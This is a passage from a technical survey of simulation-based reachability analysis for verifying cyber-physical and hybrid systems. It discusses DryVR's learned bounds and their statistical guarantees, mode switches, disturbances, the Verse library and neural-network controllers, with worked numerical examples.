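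To apply the theorem to DryVR's fit, take a whole pair of trajectories as one sample, with both starts drawn afresh. The constraint for that pair is that the line must not pass below any of its points. This is a set of linear inequalities in γ and ln K, so the problem is convex and has d = 2 unknowns. The theorem needs a rule for ties, and Campi and Garatti choose the solution with the smallest sum of squares. On the invented data this again gives the line with slope 0.118. The probability of a bad fit is then at most

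(1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1).

With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.010001 for N = 661 and 0.009914 for N = 662, so the fit needs 662 independent pairs, or 1,324 trajectories. We can then be 99% confident that the bound holds for at least 99% of new pairs at all their sampled times. With 461 pairs, the formula gives 0.055, so the risk of a bad fit could be 5.5% instead of the intended 1%.

The theory guarantees little for 20 traces. They make 10 independent pairs, and for N = 10 the formula gives 0.01 only when ε is about 0.5, so a bound fitted to those pairs would be guaranteed for only about half of fresh pairs. The case for small training sets therefore rests on the test results rather than the theorem.

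Fitting the line with a few traces and then checking it on separate data takes fewer simulations. The line is then fixed before the test pairs are drawn at random, so the simple proof is valid. If 459 independent pairs all respect the bound, the guarantee is the same as before, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. If some pairs violate the bound, one can keep the slope and raise ln K until it holds for all 459. This fit has one unknown, for which Campi and Garatti's formula also requires 459 pairs. DryVR's developers simulated 1,000 test traces for each mode, which would have been enough, since they make 500 independent pairs.

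Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, prove that such a held-out test is closely related to the scenario method of Campi and Garatti and to conformal prediction, which widens a prediction until it covers a chosen share of fresh data. All three methods depend on what counts as one sample. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that separate guarantees for each time step do not give one for the whole trajectory, because the errors at different steps can be related in any way. In the worst case the failure probabilities add up, so 100 steps with a 1% risk each would leave no guarantee. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) avoids this by giving each trajectory a single score that covers all its time steps, so the number of trajectories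 it needs does not depend on how many steps they have.

All these sample sizes assume that the initial states are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Searching for the worst initial states breaks this assumption, although those states are the most informative. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) proves a probabilistic guarantee for an algorithm that does choose its samples by searching for the largest error in the current set.

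### Why "safe" remains conditional

Even a valid guarantee limits only how often the bound fails, not by how much. Suppose a fault in a car's controller affects one start in a thousand and sends the car far off its usual path. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a start, so a bound that is wrong for all of them still meets the target of 1%. As with plain random testing, a sample of 1,324 starts also has a 27% chance of missing the fault entirely. DryVR could then report "safe" although one start in a thousand leads to a crash.

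Limiting the size of the error as well requires further assumptions. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* uses a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, an initial set without thin spikes, and a minimum sampling density. But a known Lipschitz constant already gives a discrepancy function, though often a very loose one.

The sampled pairs may also differ from the pairs that matter, because a verifier applies β to starts that are close together, while two random starts are usually far apart. If an initial set has 100 equal pieces, only 1% of random pairs have both starts in the same piece, so a bound could be wrong for all of those pairs and still be right for 99% of all pairs. DryVR's algorithm avoids this by fitting a new β for each piece that it analyses, but each fit adds a risk of error. To keep the total risk for 100 pieces below 1%, each fit may have a risk of only 0.01%, which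 takes 1,171 pairs per piece instead of 662.

For these reasons, DryVR's soundness theorem guarantees that a "safe" verdict is correct only if every fitted β is a true discrepancy function. This doesn't mean that the system is safe with 99% probability, because the sampling theorems concern the share of trajectory pairs that satisfy the bound and the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not the probability that an unsafe state is reachable. Counterexamples within a single mode do not depend on β, so they are real violations in the simulator even if β is wrong.

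### Learning from packaged simulation models

Some black-box simulators provide slightly more than trajectories. The Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard for packaging simulation models that more than 150 tools support, lets a supplier share a model without revealing its equations. *Reachability analysis of FMI models using data-driven dynamic sensitivity* (Bogomolov, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to build tubes for such packages.

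One of them uses only trajectories, simulated from the centre of a box of initial states and from N random points in the box. For each state variable and time, it finds the smallest number L for which the difference from the central trajectory is at most L times the initial distance. Comparing every run with the same central trajectory has two advantages over DryVR's fit. The samples are single trajectories and therefore independent, and L describes divergence from the central trajectory, which is exactly the comparison used to build the tube.

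Bogomolov and colleagues find L by solving a scenario program. Their formula for the sample size is simpler than Campi and Garatti's exact one, and gives 1,045 samples instead of 662. Solving the program took much of the running time, but this step seems avoidable because the solution is the largest sampled ratio for each variable. The guarantee applies to each point in time separately, so the risks can add up over a whole tube.

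Bogomolov and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, under which the box covers every reachable state at the chosen time with high confidence. It requires adding a safety margin to each constraint, and the size of that margin depends on a Lipschitz constant that is unknown for a black box. The margin can also make L very large when a sampled start is close to the centre. If the start is 0.0001 from the centre, a margin of 0.01 forces L to be at least 100, even if the trajectories never separate. They set the margin to zero in their experiments, so the stronger theorem does not cover those results.

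They estimate the unknown Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in samples. They take many batches of pairs, record the largest growth factor in each batch, and fit these maxima to a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit. The fitted limit is their estimate. It can be higher than any growth factor in the data, which corrects for the fact that samples tend to fall short of the true maximum. But the estimate converges to the true constant only as the sample grows indefinitely, and there is no guarantee for a finite sample.

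*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests the same reverse Weibull fit for systems that must stay safe while they learn their own dynamics. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) estimates the constant from data that arrive while the system is running. The estimate assumes evenly spread data, and while the data are still sparse, the computed sets may miss some reachable states.

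The other method of Bogomolov and colleagues uses an optional function of the standard that returns partial derivatives. When several packages are connected, the algorithm multiplies the derivatives along each path by which one variable influences another, then adds the products. This gives the Jacobian of the whole system, from which the algorithm computes the sensitivity matrix. It repeats this from several random starts and sets the width of the tube from the largest expansion it finds.

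The system x' = x², with starts between 0.8 and 1.2, shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the highest sampled start is 1.19. At t = 0.5 its trajectory has reached 2.938, while the trajectory from the central start, 1, has reached 2, so L = 0.938/0.19 = 4.94. The top of the tube is then 2 + 0.2 × 4.94 = 2.988, slightly below the true value of 3. Trajectories that start above 1.198 leave the tube, by at most about 0.012. Replacing L with the sensitivity at 1.19, which is 6.10, puts the top at 3.22, a valid bound. Donzé and Maler's estimate, which uses only the sensitivity at the centre, put it at 2.8.

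Sampling the sensitivity at several starts does not guarantee a valid bound either. In this example the bound is valid only if at least one sampled start is above 1.106, and ten random starts all fall below that about 7% of the time. Bogomolov and colleagues prove their sampling theorems for the method based on trajectories.

On random linear systems with up to six variables, the sensitivity method reproduced the true growth factors almost exactly. The trajectory method was less accurate, and its error fell little after about 80 samples. On a Van der Pol oscillator with a large initial set, both methods produced tubes for the full 5 time units, while Flow*, which works from equations, did not finish. The comparison is uneven because Flow* computes sets that provably contain every trajectory. The sensitivity method can't handle packages whose variables depend on each other in a loop within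 a single time step. It also integrates the sensitivities of connected packages with Euler's method, whose error Bogomolov and colleagues measured but did not bound.

### Learning the whole tube

One can also estimate the radius of the tube directly, instead of a growth rate. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) does this for differential equations whose right-hand side is a neural network. At each time step, its algorithm samples starting points on the surface of the initial ball and uses gradients to find nearby ones that end further from the central trajectory. It then marks the part of the surface around each sampled point that it can treat as covered, and continues until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. Sampling only the surface is enough because trajectories depend continuously on their starting points and never merge, so the outermost states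 always come from the boundary of the ball.

GoTube, a later tool by Gruenbacher and colleagues, extends this approach. *TubeDAgger* (2025) explains that the size of each covered patch depends on how fast nearby trajectories can separate, and that GoTube bounds this rate statistically from the samples. If the sample misses a small region of fast separation, a patch may be too large and the tube too narrow. But GoTube computes each radius separately, so errors don't build up from step to step. *TubeDAgger* uses GoTube to build a tube around the states that a learned expert policy visits, aiming to reduce how often the expert must intervene.

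All the methods so far start again whenever the initial set changes. *NeuReach* (Sun and Mitra, 2022) trains a neural network once and reuses it for many initial sets. The network takes a description of the initial set and a time, and returns a matrix that defines an ellipsoid around the simulated central state. Training penalises the network when a sampled trajectory lies outside its ellipsoid. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because otherwise the network could avoid the first penalty by making them enormous. The parameter λ balances the two penalties.

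After training, a query takes about 0.3 milliseconds for a system with eight state variables and a neural-network controller, which is fast enough to check a new set of possible states while a vehicle is moving. With the same training data, NeuReach's sets were tighter and more accurate than DryVR's. Sun and Mitra also used NeuReach to check safety properties of a difficult F-16 aircraft benchmark, and believe they were the first to verify any of its scenarios. The verification is statistical, because a trajectory can still leave a learned ellipsoid.

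Sun and Mitra prove a bound on the probability of this error, but with the default settings it is too weak to be informative. One term in the bound is (12/α) × L × √(p/N), where α is a training setting, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, p is the number of network parameters and N is the number of training samples. By default, α is 0.001 and N is 100,000, and the connections between the two hidden layers alone have 64 × 64 = 4,096 parameters. The term is therefore more than 2,400 × L, so the bound exceeds 1 unless L is below about 0.0004.

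The theorem also assumes that all the samples are independent, which isn't true of the default training data. The program draws 100 initial sets, simulates 10 trajectories from each, and samples each trajectory at 100 times, so the 100,000 samples come from only 1,000 simulations. Testing the finished network on fresh samples would solve both problems. If 459 independent combinations of initial set, start and time all pass, one can be 99% confident that the error is at most 1%.

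Even then, the 1% is an average over initial sets as well as starts and times, so a network could be right for 99% of initial sets and wrong for every trajectory from the rest. Anyone relying on the answer for a particular set should therefore test that set separately, which gives up some of the speed advantage.

*From Global to Local* (2026) uses the same combination of learning and testing to find the starting states from which a controller can reach a target without entering forbidden states. Reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, produces both the controller and a function that estimates whether it can do this from a given starting state. The scenario method then checks that function probabilistically.

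### Using partial knowledge of the dynamics

Recent methods often obtain stronger guarantees by assuming more about the system. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) assumes that a Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions, describes the true dynamics well. The method draws finitely many plausible dynamics from this model and simulates each one. It then widens each trajectory to cover the difference between the true dynamics and the closest sample. The resulting set contains the true trajectory with high probability.

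The widening depends strongly on the Lipschitz constant L for one time step. If the closest sampled dynamics are wrong by at most 0.001 at each step, the accumulated error after 50 steps can reach 0.05 when L = 1, but 1.16 when L = 1.1. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* reduces L by adding feedback control, which pulls trajectories together, and by measuring distance in better-chosen coordinates. The sampled functions also help because only the closest sample's error grows this way, not the full uncertainty about the dynamics.

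If approximate equations are available, one can compute a contraction metric from them and learn only their error. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trains a predictor of how far the true system departs from its model, then calibrates the predictions with conformal prediction. The calibrated predictions and the metric together give a tube around a planned trajectory with a statistical guarantee. In a simulation with three state variables and deliberately wrong model parameters, the method kept a system on its planned path.

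When the exact equations are known, learning need not weaken the proof. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) searches a family of formulas for a contraction metric and then checks the result separately. The check evaluates the contraction condition on a grid of states and uses a Lipschitz bound to cover the states in between. For example, suppose the condition requires a quantity to stay below zero. If the quantity's largest value on the grid is −0.1 and its Lipschitz constant is 5, the condition also holds at every state less than 0.02 from a grid point. A bad search may fail to find a metric, but it can't make the check accept a false one. This check can't be used with a black-box simulator, because both the contraction condition and the Lipschitz bound come from the equations.

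## Mode switches, disturbances and interacting components

So far, each system has followed a single set of equations with no outside influence, but most machines are more complicated. A car switches between modes such as cruising, braking and changing lane, and wind and other drivers also affect its motion. A proof for such a system needs bounds that still hold when the mode changes and when inputs vary.

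### What a switch does to neighbouring trajectories

A hybrid system changes mode when its state meets a switching condition, or guard. Suppose x moves at a rate of 1 until it reaches the guard at x = 1, and at a rate of 3 from then on. Within either mode, two trajectories stay the same distance apart, so |x − y| is a valid discrepancy function for each mode, but it isn't valid across the switch. A trajectory from 0.9 reaches the guard after 0.1 seconds and one from 0.8 after 0.2 seconds. Between those times, the first moves at 3 while the second still moves at 1, so the distance between them grows from 0.1 to 0.3.

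Some switches also reset part of the state. If a ball hits the ground at 5 metres per second and loses no energy, its velocity switches to 5 metres per second upwards. If two such balls fall almost side by side, the lower one bounces first, and their velocities briefly differ by 10 metres per second.

The worst case is when one trajectory switches modes and its neighbour never does. Suppose a ball thrown straight up triggers a switch if it reaches a height of 5 metres. A throw that peaks at 5.001 metres triggers it and one that peaks at 4.999 metres doesn't, so the system may behave completely differently afterwards. If it does, the distance between the two trajectories doesn't shrink to zero as their initial states approach each other. No function can meet the second condition on β for such a system, so verifiers compute a bound for each mode and handle the switch separately.

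### Restarting from the overlap

In *Progress on powertrain verification challenge with C2E2*, Fan, Duggirala and colleagues (2015) explain that C2E2 handles a mode switch by building a tube for the current mode, finding where it overlaps a guard, and using the overlap as the initial set for the next mode. If only part of the tube overlaps the guard, the verifier has to follow both the states that switch and those that don't. The method is sound because a trajectory can switch only inside the overlap.

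In the example with rates 1 and 3, the tube for starting values between 0.8 and 0.9 meets the guard between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. By 0.3 seconds, every trajectory has spent between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds in the faster mode, so x lies between 1.3 and 1.6, which is the exact range.

The result is usually looser. When trajectories graze a guard, only just touching or narrowly missing it, the tube can overlap a guard that no trajectory reaches. The verifier then explores a mode change that never happens. This can't make a "safe" verdict false, but it may prevent one. Splitting the initial set removes this false mode change if the trajectories miss the guard by some margin. Relative completeness therefore needs a stronger condition than before, namely that the system stays safe even with a slightly larger initial set, guards and unsafe set.

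Error also builds up from switch to switch. The overlap can have an awkward shape, and enclosing it in a ball or box adds states that the system never visits. Suppose the states in a square box rotate by 45 degrees between switches. The smallest upright box around them is then √2 times as wide. After ten switches, the box is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true set has not grown.

### Correcting the sensitivity matrix

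Donzé and Maler keep a single simulation through the switch and correct its sensitivity matrix s instead. They describe the guard by an equation g(x) = 0, with dynamics f₁ before the switch and f₂ after it. If the switch leaves the state itself unchanged, the matrix jumps from s⁻ to

s⁺ = s⁻ + (f₂ − f₁)(∇g·s⁻)/(∇g·f₁),

where ∇g is the vector of partial derivatives of g. The row ∇g·s⁻ measures how much closer to the guard a small change in the start puts the state. Dividing it by ∇g·f₁, the speed at which the trajectory approaches the guard, gives how much earlier the neighbour switches. During that time, the neighbour moves at f₂ instead of f₁. In the example, the sensitivity jumps from 1 to 1 + (3 − 1) × 1/1 = 3, which matches the growth in distance from 0.1 to 0.3.

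The corrected matrix is right only once every trajectory from the initial ball has switched. Suppose the ball has centre 0.85 and radius 0.05. Just before the central trajectory switches at 0.15 seconds, the sensitivity is still 1, so the estimated tube radius is 0.05. But the trajectory from 0.9 has already spent 0.05 seconds in the faster mode and is 0.15 ahead of the central one. The tube is too narrow by a factor of three, even though the dynamics in each mode are simple. A proof would need another way to bound the trajectories between the first and last switch.

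The formula fails at grazing contact because it divides by the speed of approach. A ball that peaks 1 millimetre above the trigger height passes it at 0.14 metres per second. If it peaks a hundredth of a millimetre above, it passes at 0.014 metres per second, and the correction is ten times as large. If it only touches the trigger height, the speed is zero. Donzé and Maler assume that neither the simulated trajectory nor its neighbours meet the guard at a tangent. They argue that the starts that break this assumption very likely have zero measure, so a random simulation would almost never hit one. But a proof has to cover every start. Donzé and Maler also left extending their error theorems to hybrid systems for later work.

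### DryVR's graph of modes

In many industrial systems, the code that chooses the mode is short and readable, but the physics within each mode is available only as a simulator. DryVR users therefore provide a black-box simulator for each mode, along with a graph whose nodes are modes and whose arrows are the permitted switches. Each arrow is labelled with the earliest and latest time at which the switch may happen, counted from entry into the current mode. The graph has no loops, so every run has a limited number of switches.

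DryVR works through the graph from its first node. At each node, it learns β from simulations and builds a tube up to the latest switching time. It then uses the part of the tube between the earliest and latest switching times as an initial set for the next node. If the result is inconclusive, DryVR splits the initial set, the switching intervals or both.

Splitting the intervals helps because a single box ignores how the variables depend on each other. Suppose car A follows 15 metres behind car B, both at 10 metres per second, and A starts to brake at some time between 1 and 2 seconds. When A starts to brake, it is between 10 and 20 metres from its starting point, and B is between 25 and 35 metres from that same point. A box around these positions includes A at 20 and B at 25, so the gap appears to shrink to 5 metres. If the interval is split at 1.5 seconds, the smallest gap in either box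 is 10 metres.

Grazing is impossible in this set-up, because every trajectory switches at a permitted time whatever its state. However, the user has to translate a rule such as "brake when the gap falls below 20 metres" into a time interval. The proof covers the real car only if that interval contains every moment at which the car might brake.

Fan and colleagues tested DryVR on several driving manoeuvres. In AutoPassing, car A pulls out, overtakes car B and returns to its lane, but gives up if B accelerates too early. In Merge, A moves from the left lane into the right lane behind B. Merge3 adds a third car, C, to the overtaking manoeuvre, and it always stays ahead of B. A state is unsafe if two cars are too close. The shortest run through each graph lasts 50 time units:

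| Scenario | Start of A | Start of B | Start of C | Refinements | Verdict | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPassing | −1 to 1 | 14 to 16 | – | 4 | safe | 208.4 |
| AutoPassing | −1 to 1 | 4 to 6.5 | – | 5 | unsafe | 152.5 |
| Merge | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 | – | 0 | safe | 55.0 |
| Merge | −5 to 5 | 2 to 10 | – | not given | unsafe | 38.7 |
| Merge3 | −3 to 3 | 14 to 23 | 36 to 45 | 4 | safe | 197.6 |
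| Merge3 | −3 to 3 | 14 to 15 | 16 to 20 | not given | unsafe | 21.3 |

The starting positions are measured along the road. For car A in Merge, the published table gives the range across the road instead, which is probably a misprint.

DryVR tries random runs before it builds any tubes and stops if one is unsafe. This probably explains the two missing refinement counts. The unsafe AutoPassing case took five refinements, so its verdict probably came from a piece of tube that lay entirely inside the unsafe set. The simulations behind such a tube restart in each mode and don't form a single run. Unlike a collision in a random run, such a verdict therefore depends on the learned β.

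In a simpler version of AutoPassing, B always cruises and A starts between 0 and 2. DryVR proved this version safe when B starts between 15 and 17, but found a counterexample when B starts between 30 and 40. The longer gap is probably worse because A changes lanes at set times, so it moves back before it is clear of B.

In Fan and colleagues' emergency braking example, a car approaches a stopped one, and either of two sensors can trigger the brakes, one between times 1 and 2 and the other between 2.5 and 3.5. They verified a simpler graph that allows braking at any time between 0.5 and 4.5. This range includes every switching time in the two-sensor graph, so the proof applies to that graph too. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether one graph covers another in this way. They give no running times for the braking example.

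### The powertrain benchmark

C2E2 uses the equations of motion, so its proofs don't depend on a learned β. In 2015, its developers applied it to a set of engine-control models other researchers had published as a challenge for verification tools. The controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio near 14.7, or near 12.5 in power mode, because the ratio affects emissions, fuel efficiency and torque. In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues wrote that they believed theirs was the first proof for any model in the set. Flow* could not verify the model they verified.

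They made the problem manageable with several simplifications:

- They chose the simplest of the three models, which has polynomial equations and four modes: startup, normal, power and sensor failure. The most complex model also has look-up tables and time delays.
- They replaced the driver's free choice of throttle with two families of driving behaviour. In one, the engine switches from startup to normal between 9.00 and 9.01 time units. In the other, it goes from startup to normal, then to power and back to normal.
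- They left out requirements that involve an integral over time.
- In startup and power modes, one of the four main variables stays constant and doesn't affect the others, so they computed β for the remaining three.

The proofs also depended on the change of coordinates from the Jacobian method. Fan and colleagues report that each change multiplied the tube radius by 20 in startup mode and by about 200 in the other modes. They therefore kept the same coordinates for 3,000 steps, or 3 time units. Over that time, the tube shrinks enough to offset a factor of 200 only if the growth rate is below about −1.77, since e^(−1.77 × 3) is about 1/200.

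Each run lasted 20 time units. Eight of the ten results were as follows:

| Mode | Allowed deviation from the target ratio | Verdict | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 20%, from time 9 | holds | 53 | 11 min 58 s |
| startup | 20%, up to time 9 | holds | 50 | 10 min 21 s |
| startup | 2%, up to time 9 | fails | 2 | 24 s |
| normal | 5%, from time 9 | holds | 50 | 10 min 28 s |
| normal | 2%, from 1 to 4 time units after the throttle opens | holds | 50 | 10 min 15 s |
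| power | 10%, from time 9 | fails | 4 | 43 s |
| power | 5%, from 1 to 4 time units after entry | holds | 53 | 11 min 35 s |
| power | 5%, from 0.5 to 4 time units after entry | fails | 4 | 45 s |

The 10% limit in power mode was probably impossible to meet. The target ratio drops from 14.7 to 12.5 when the mode changes, but the real ratio can't change instantly. A ratio of 14.7 is 17.6% above the new target, which is within the 20% limit but not the 10% one.

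DryVR later analysed a more detailed and realistic engine model with a sampled controller. The requirement was also tighter: the ratio had to be within 0.1 of its target from 4 seconds after the engine entered normal or power mode. DryVR returned "safe" after 217 seconds and two refinements, but this result depends on the learned β.

Fan and colleagues also use the engine to show how a short analysis can cover any number of switches. If a graph begins and ends in the same mode, and every state at the end lies inside the initial set, repeating the graph reaches no new states. In their example, the engine goes from startup to normal to power, then repeatedly back to normal and power. On its first arrival in power mode, the ratio was between 14.68 and 14.71, and one cycle later it was between 14.69 and 14.70. The other variables also stayed within their earlier ranges, so if one cycle is safe,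 every later cycle is too. This works only if the dynamics shrink the tube by more than the switches widen it.

### Disturbances

Disturbances also separate trajectories, even when two runs start in exactly the same state. Write the system as x' = f(x,u), where the input u may be a gust of wind, a driver's command or the state of another machine. Compare a trajectory with input u to one with input w, and let p and q be their states at some moment. Their rates of change differ by

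f(p,u) − f(q,w) = [f(p,u) − f(q,u)] + [f(q,u) − f(q,w)].

Both terms in the first bracket have the same input, so it makes the distance d grow at a rate of at most b·d, where b is the bound from the Jacobian. The second bracket has length at most L‖u − w‖, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the input. Therefore d' ≤ bd + L‖u − w‖. Multiplying by e^(−bt) and integrating gives

d(t) ≤ e^(bt)d(0) + L ∫₀ᵗ e^(b(t−s))‖u(s) − w(s)‖ ds.

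The first term is the familiar bound for different starts, and the integral adds up the effect of different inputs.

For example, let x' = −x + u, where the disturbance u stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The verifier simulates with u = 0 from the centre of a ball of radius 0.2. The tube radius is then 0.2e^(−t) + 0.1(1 − e^(−t)), which is 0.114 after 2 seconds and tends to 0.1. Splitting the ball doesn't reduce the second term, which comes from the disturbance, just as it doesn't reduce the error from a mismatch between simulator and machine.

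Huang and Mitra (2014), in *Proofs from simulations and modular annotations*, introduced a general version of this bound, the input-to-state discrepancy:

d(t) ≤ β(d(0),t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(‖u(s) − w(s)‖) ds,

where γ is zero when the inputs agree. Their integral has no decay factor, so old disturbances count as much as recent ones. In the example, γ(r) = r is the smallest valid choice, and the integral allows a distance of 0.1t. After 10 seconds this is 1, ten times the true limit.

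Huang and Mitra expected the user to supply β and γ. Fan and Mitra's step-by-step algorithm computes a local version. For each step of length τ, it first widens the region by l·L·τ·e^(Lτ) so that the region contains the trajectories for every allowed input. Here l is the diameter of the set of possible inputs and L is the Lipschitz constant of f.

### Combining bounds for components

Input-to-state bounds also make it possible to analyse a large system part by part, because one component's state can be another's input. Take two components, x' = −2x + y and y' = −2y + x. Let p and q now be the distances between two trajectories in the first and second component. The bound above gives

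p' ≤ −2p + q and q' ≤ −2q + p.

Replacing each "≤" with "=" gives a system of two equations whose solution bounds both distances. Neither distance can exceed its bound first, because each grows faster only if the other is larger. If both distances start at 0.1, the bound on each is 0.1e^(−t), which is 0.0135 after 2 seconds.

The same two equations would work if each component had 50 variables, as long as the growth rates and coupling strength were the same. In general, Huang and Mitra reduce a system of N components with n variables each to a smaller system of N equations instead of nN. The verifier still simulates the full system but takes the tube radius from the smaller one. If an engineer reconnects the components differently, only the smaller system changes. The method is sound and relatively complete.

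Components that are stable alone may become unstable when connected. If the coupling in the example is 3 instead of 1, the distances grow like e^t and reach 0.739 after 2 seconds. The small system still gives a valid bound for a finite time. By contrast, *A composition theorem for bisimulation functions* (2013) requires a small-gain condition, which limits how strongly the components may amplify each other's deviations. In the example, this condition would require a coupling below 2.

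The missing decay factor loosens the bound here too. With β(d,t) = d·e^(−2t) and γ(r) = r, Huang and Mitra's form bounds the distance after 2 seconds by 0.248 for the original coupling, which is 18 times the true distance. The bound grows like e^t, although the real trajectories converge.

### Verse: scenarios with several agents

Another problem is that the number of combined modes multiplies with each vehicle added to a system. Four cars with three modes each have 81 combinations, and most verification tools need a description of all of them. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library that generates the combinations only as they arise.

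In Verse, the user writes each agent's decisions as ordinary Python "if" statements and supplies a simulator for its motion. A map defines the tracks the agents can follow and blocks a change to a lane that doesn't exist. A sensor function defines what each agent can observe of the others, and it can return a range instead of a single value. For example, if a car measures positions only to within 0.5 metres, Verse widens the other cars' positions by that amount when it checks whether the car might change lane.

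Verse then builds a tree in which each node holds one mode for every agent and a set of possible states. It computes how these states evolve over a short time, checks which "if" conditions they could satisfy, and adds a branch for each possible decision. Most of the published examples use DryVR to compute the tubes, and some use NeuReach, so their "safe" verdicts depend on learned bounds, as they do when these tools are used alone.

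In one example, a drone avoids another by moving to the track above or below, and Verse showed that the two stay at least 1 metre apart. When a third drone and a forbidden region were added, Verse found that the first drone enters the region if it moves down. In another example, Verse found that three cars were safe on straight lanes, but it found a possible safety violation when one line of code was changed to put them on a curved road. Verse can also reuse earlier results when a user edits a scenario. This made repeating an identical analysis almost ten times faster, but it hardly helped when the initial states had changed.

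In *Code-Level Verification for Autonomy (TC2)*, Li, Song and colleagues (2023) applied Verse to a drone model with 18 state variables and an adaptive controller. They computed reachable sets for a drone whose mass varied in a way unknown to the controller, and for control delays of 20 to 150 milliseconds.

Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also titled *Verse*, prove that the hybrid system Verse generates has exactly the same behaviours as the scenario the user wrote. Verse took 90 seconds on a laptop to analyse a scenario with seven cars, visiting 37 combinations of modes. The choice of tube affects the number of combinations visited as well as the running time. For three cars on an imported road map, Verse visited 7 combinations with DryVR but 49 with NeuReach, whose looser tubes satisfied more of the switching conditions.

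A line of braking cars shows how error accumulates. The front car brakes, and each of the others brakes when a car ahead is within 18 metres. No car may come within 1 metre of the next. Li and colleagues compared Verse with JuliaReach, which works from equations and uses sets that keep the links between variables. The true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres:

| Cars | Gap proved by Verse (metres) | Gap proved by JuliaReach (metres) | Verse (seconds) | JuliaReach (seconds) |
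|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.13 | 11.88 | 1.84 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 7.70 | 11.90 | 6.22 | 242.6 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 11.97 | 21.50 | 446.8 |

Verse is much faster, partly because it visited only 11 of the 81 combinations for four cars. But each extra car reduces the gap it can prove by about 3.4 metres, because uncertainty about when one car brakes carries over to the car behind. If the trend continued, Verse would prove a gap of only about 0.8 metres for five cars and would need refinement to show that they are safe.

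Frequent switching has an even larger effect. Li and colleagues modelled a controller that updates 100 times a second, first as part of the simulator and then with a mode switch at each update. After 1 second, the final set was 1.21 times as wide as the initial set in the first version and 105 times as wide in the second, which had 124 switches. On a gearbox with frequent impacts, the final set was 1,915 times as wide as the initial set with Verse, 17.6 times with CORA and 2.18 times with JuliaReach. Verse encloses the states in a new upright box at every switch, whereas the other two tools use shapes that can tilt or bend. Early work on a version of Verse with more flexible sets has reduced the width of the sets by up to half.

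Verse also can't represent agents that influence each other continuously. One car can react to another only by changing mode, so Verse can't model a cruise controller that constantly adjusts a car's speed in response to the car ahead. Huang and Mitra's input-to-state bounds cover this kind of coupling, but Verse doesn't include them.

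## Systems with neural-network controllers or camera perception

In the examples so far, a person wrote the control rule, but a neural network can also compute the commands. Suppose the controlled machine, called the plant, obeys x' = f(x,u), and a network π supplies the command u = π(x). Together they form the closed loop x' = f(x,π(x)). This is still a differential equation, so the earlier methods apply in principle. The hard part is finding a tight bound on how fast its trajectories separate.

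The Jacobian of the closed loop is ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·Dπ(x), where Dπ is the network's Jacobian. Dπ is a product of the network's weight matrices and the slopes of its units, and it can vary sharply between neighbouring states. A common unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If the weight into a ReLU is 10 and the weight out of it is −5, the network's slope drops by 50 at the state where the unit switches on. The derivative doesn't exist at that state, and a tube that straddles it has to allow for the slopes on both sides.

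A Lipschitz constant needs no derivatives. If no unit has a slope above 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network. This product is usually far too large, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Three layers with norm 5 give a constant of 125. At an exponential growth rate of 125 per second, a tube could widen by a factor of e^12.5, or about 270,000, in a tenth of a second.

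### Bounding the plant and the controller together

Bounding the plant and the controller separately gives a loose bound, even with an exact Lipschitz constant for the network. Take x' = x + π(x), where the slope of π is always between −3 and −1. The plant alone, x' = x, drives trajectories apart at rate 1, and the controller pulls them together at a rate between 1 and 3. The combined rate lies between −2 and 0, so the distance between trajectories never grows. The separate Lipschitz constants, 1 and 3, add up to 4, which allows the distance to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 54.6, after 1 second.

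Matrix measures keep the sign that a Lipschitz constant discards, and in this example adding them gives the right answer, 1 − 1 = 0. With more variables, adding the measures can still greatly overestimate how fast distances grow. Suppose a controller pushes a unit mass with the force −x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is its position and x₂ its velocity. For Euclidean distance, the plant's matrix [0 1; 0 0] has measure 0.5 and the controller's matrix [0 0; −1 −2] has measure 0.118. Adding these measures gives a bound that allows distances to grow by a factor of 22 in 5 seconds. But adding the matrices first gives [0 1; −1 −2], which has measure 0, so distances never grow.

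*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) uses a separate construction that treats the closed loop as one system when the plant is linear. For nonlinear plants, *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses Lipschitz bounds on the network to over-estimate how fast neighbouring closed-loop trajectories diverge, then splits the parts of the state set where the estimated divergence is fastest.

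### Interval bounds on the network's Jacobian

A tighter method computes an interval for each entry of Dπ over a small box of states and adds the plant's Jacobian before taking any norm. A network with two hidden units shows how this works:

π(x) = ln(1 + e^(−x)) − 3 ln(1 + e^x).

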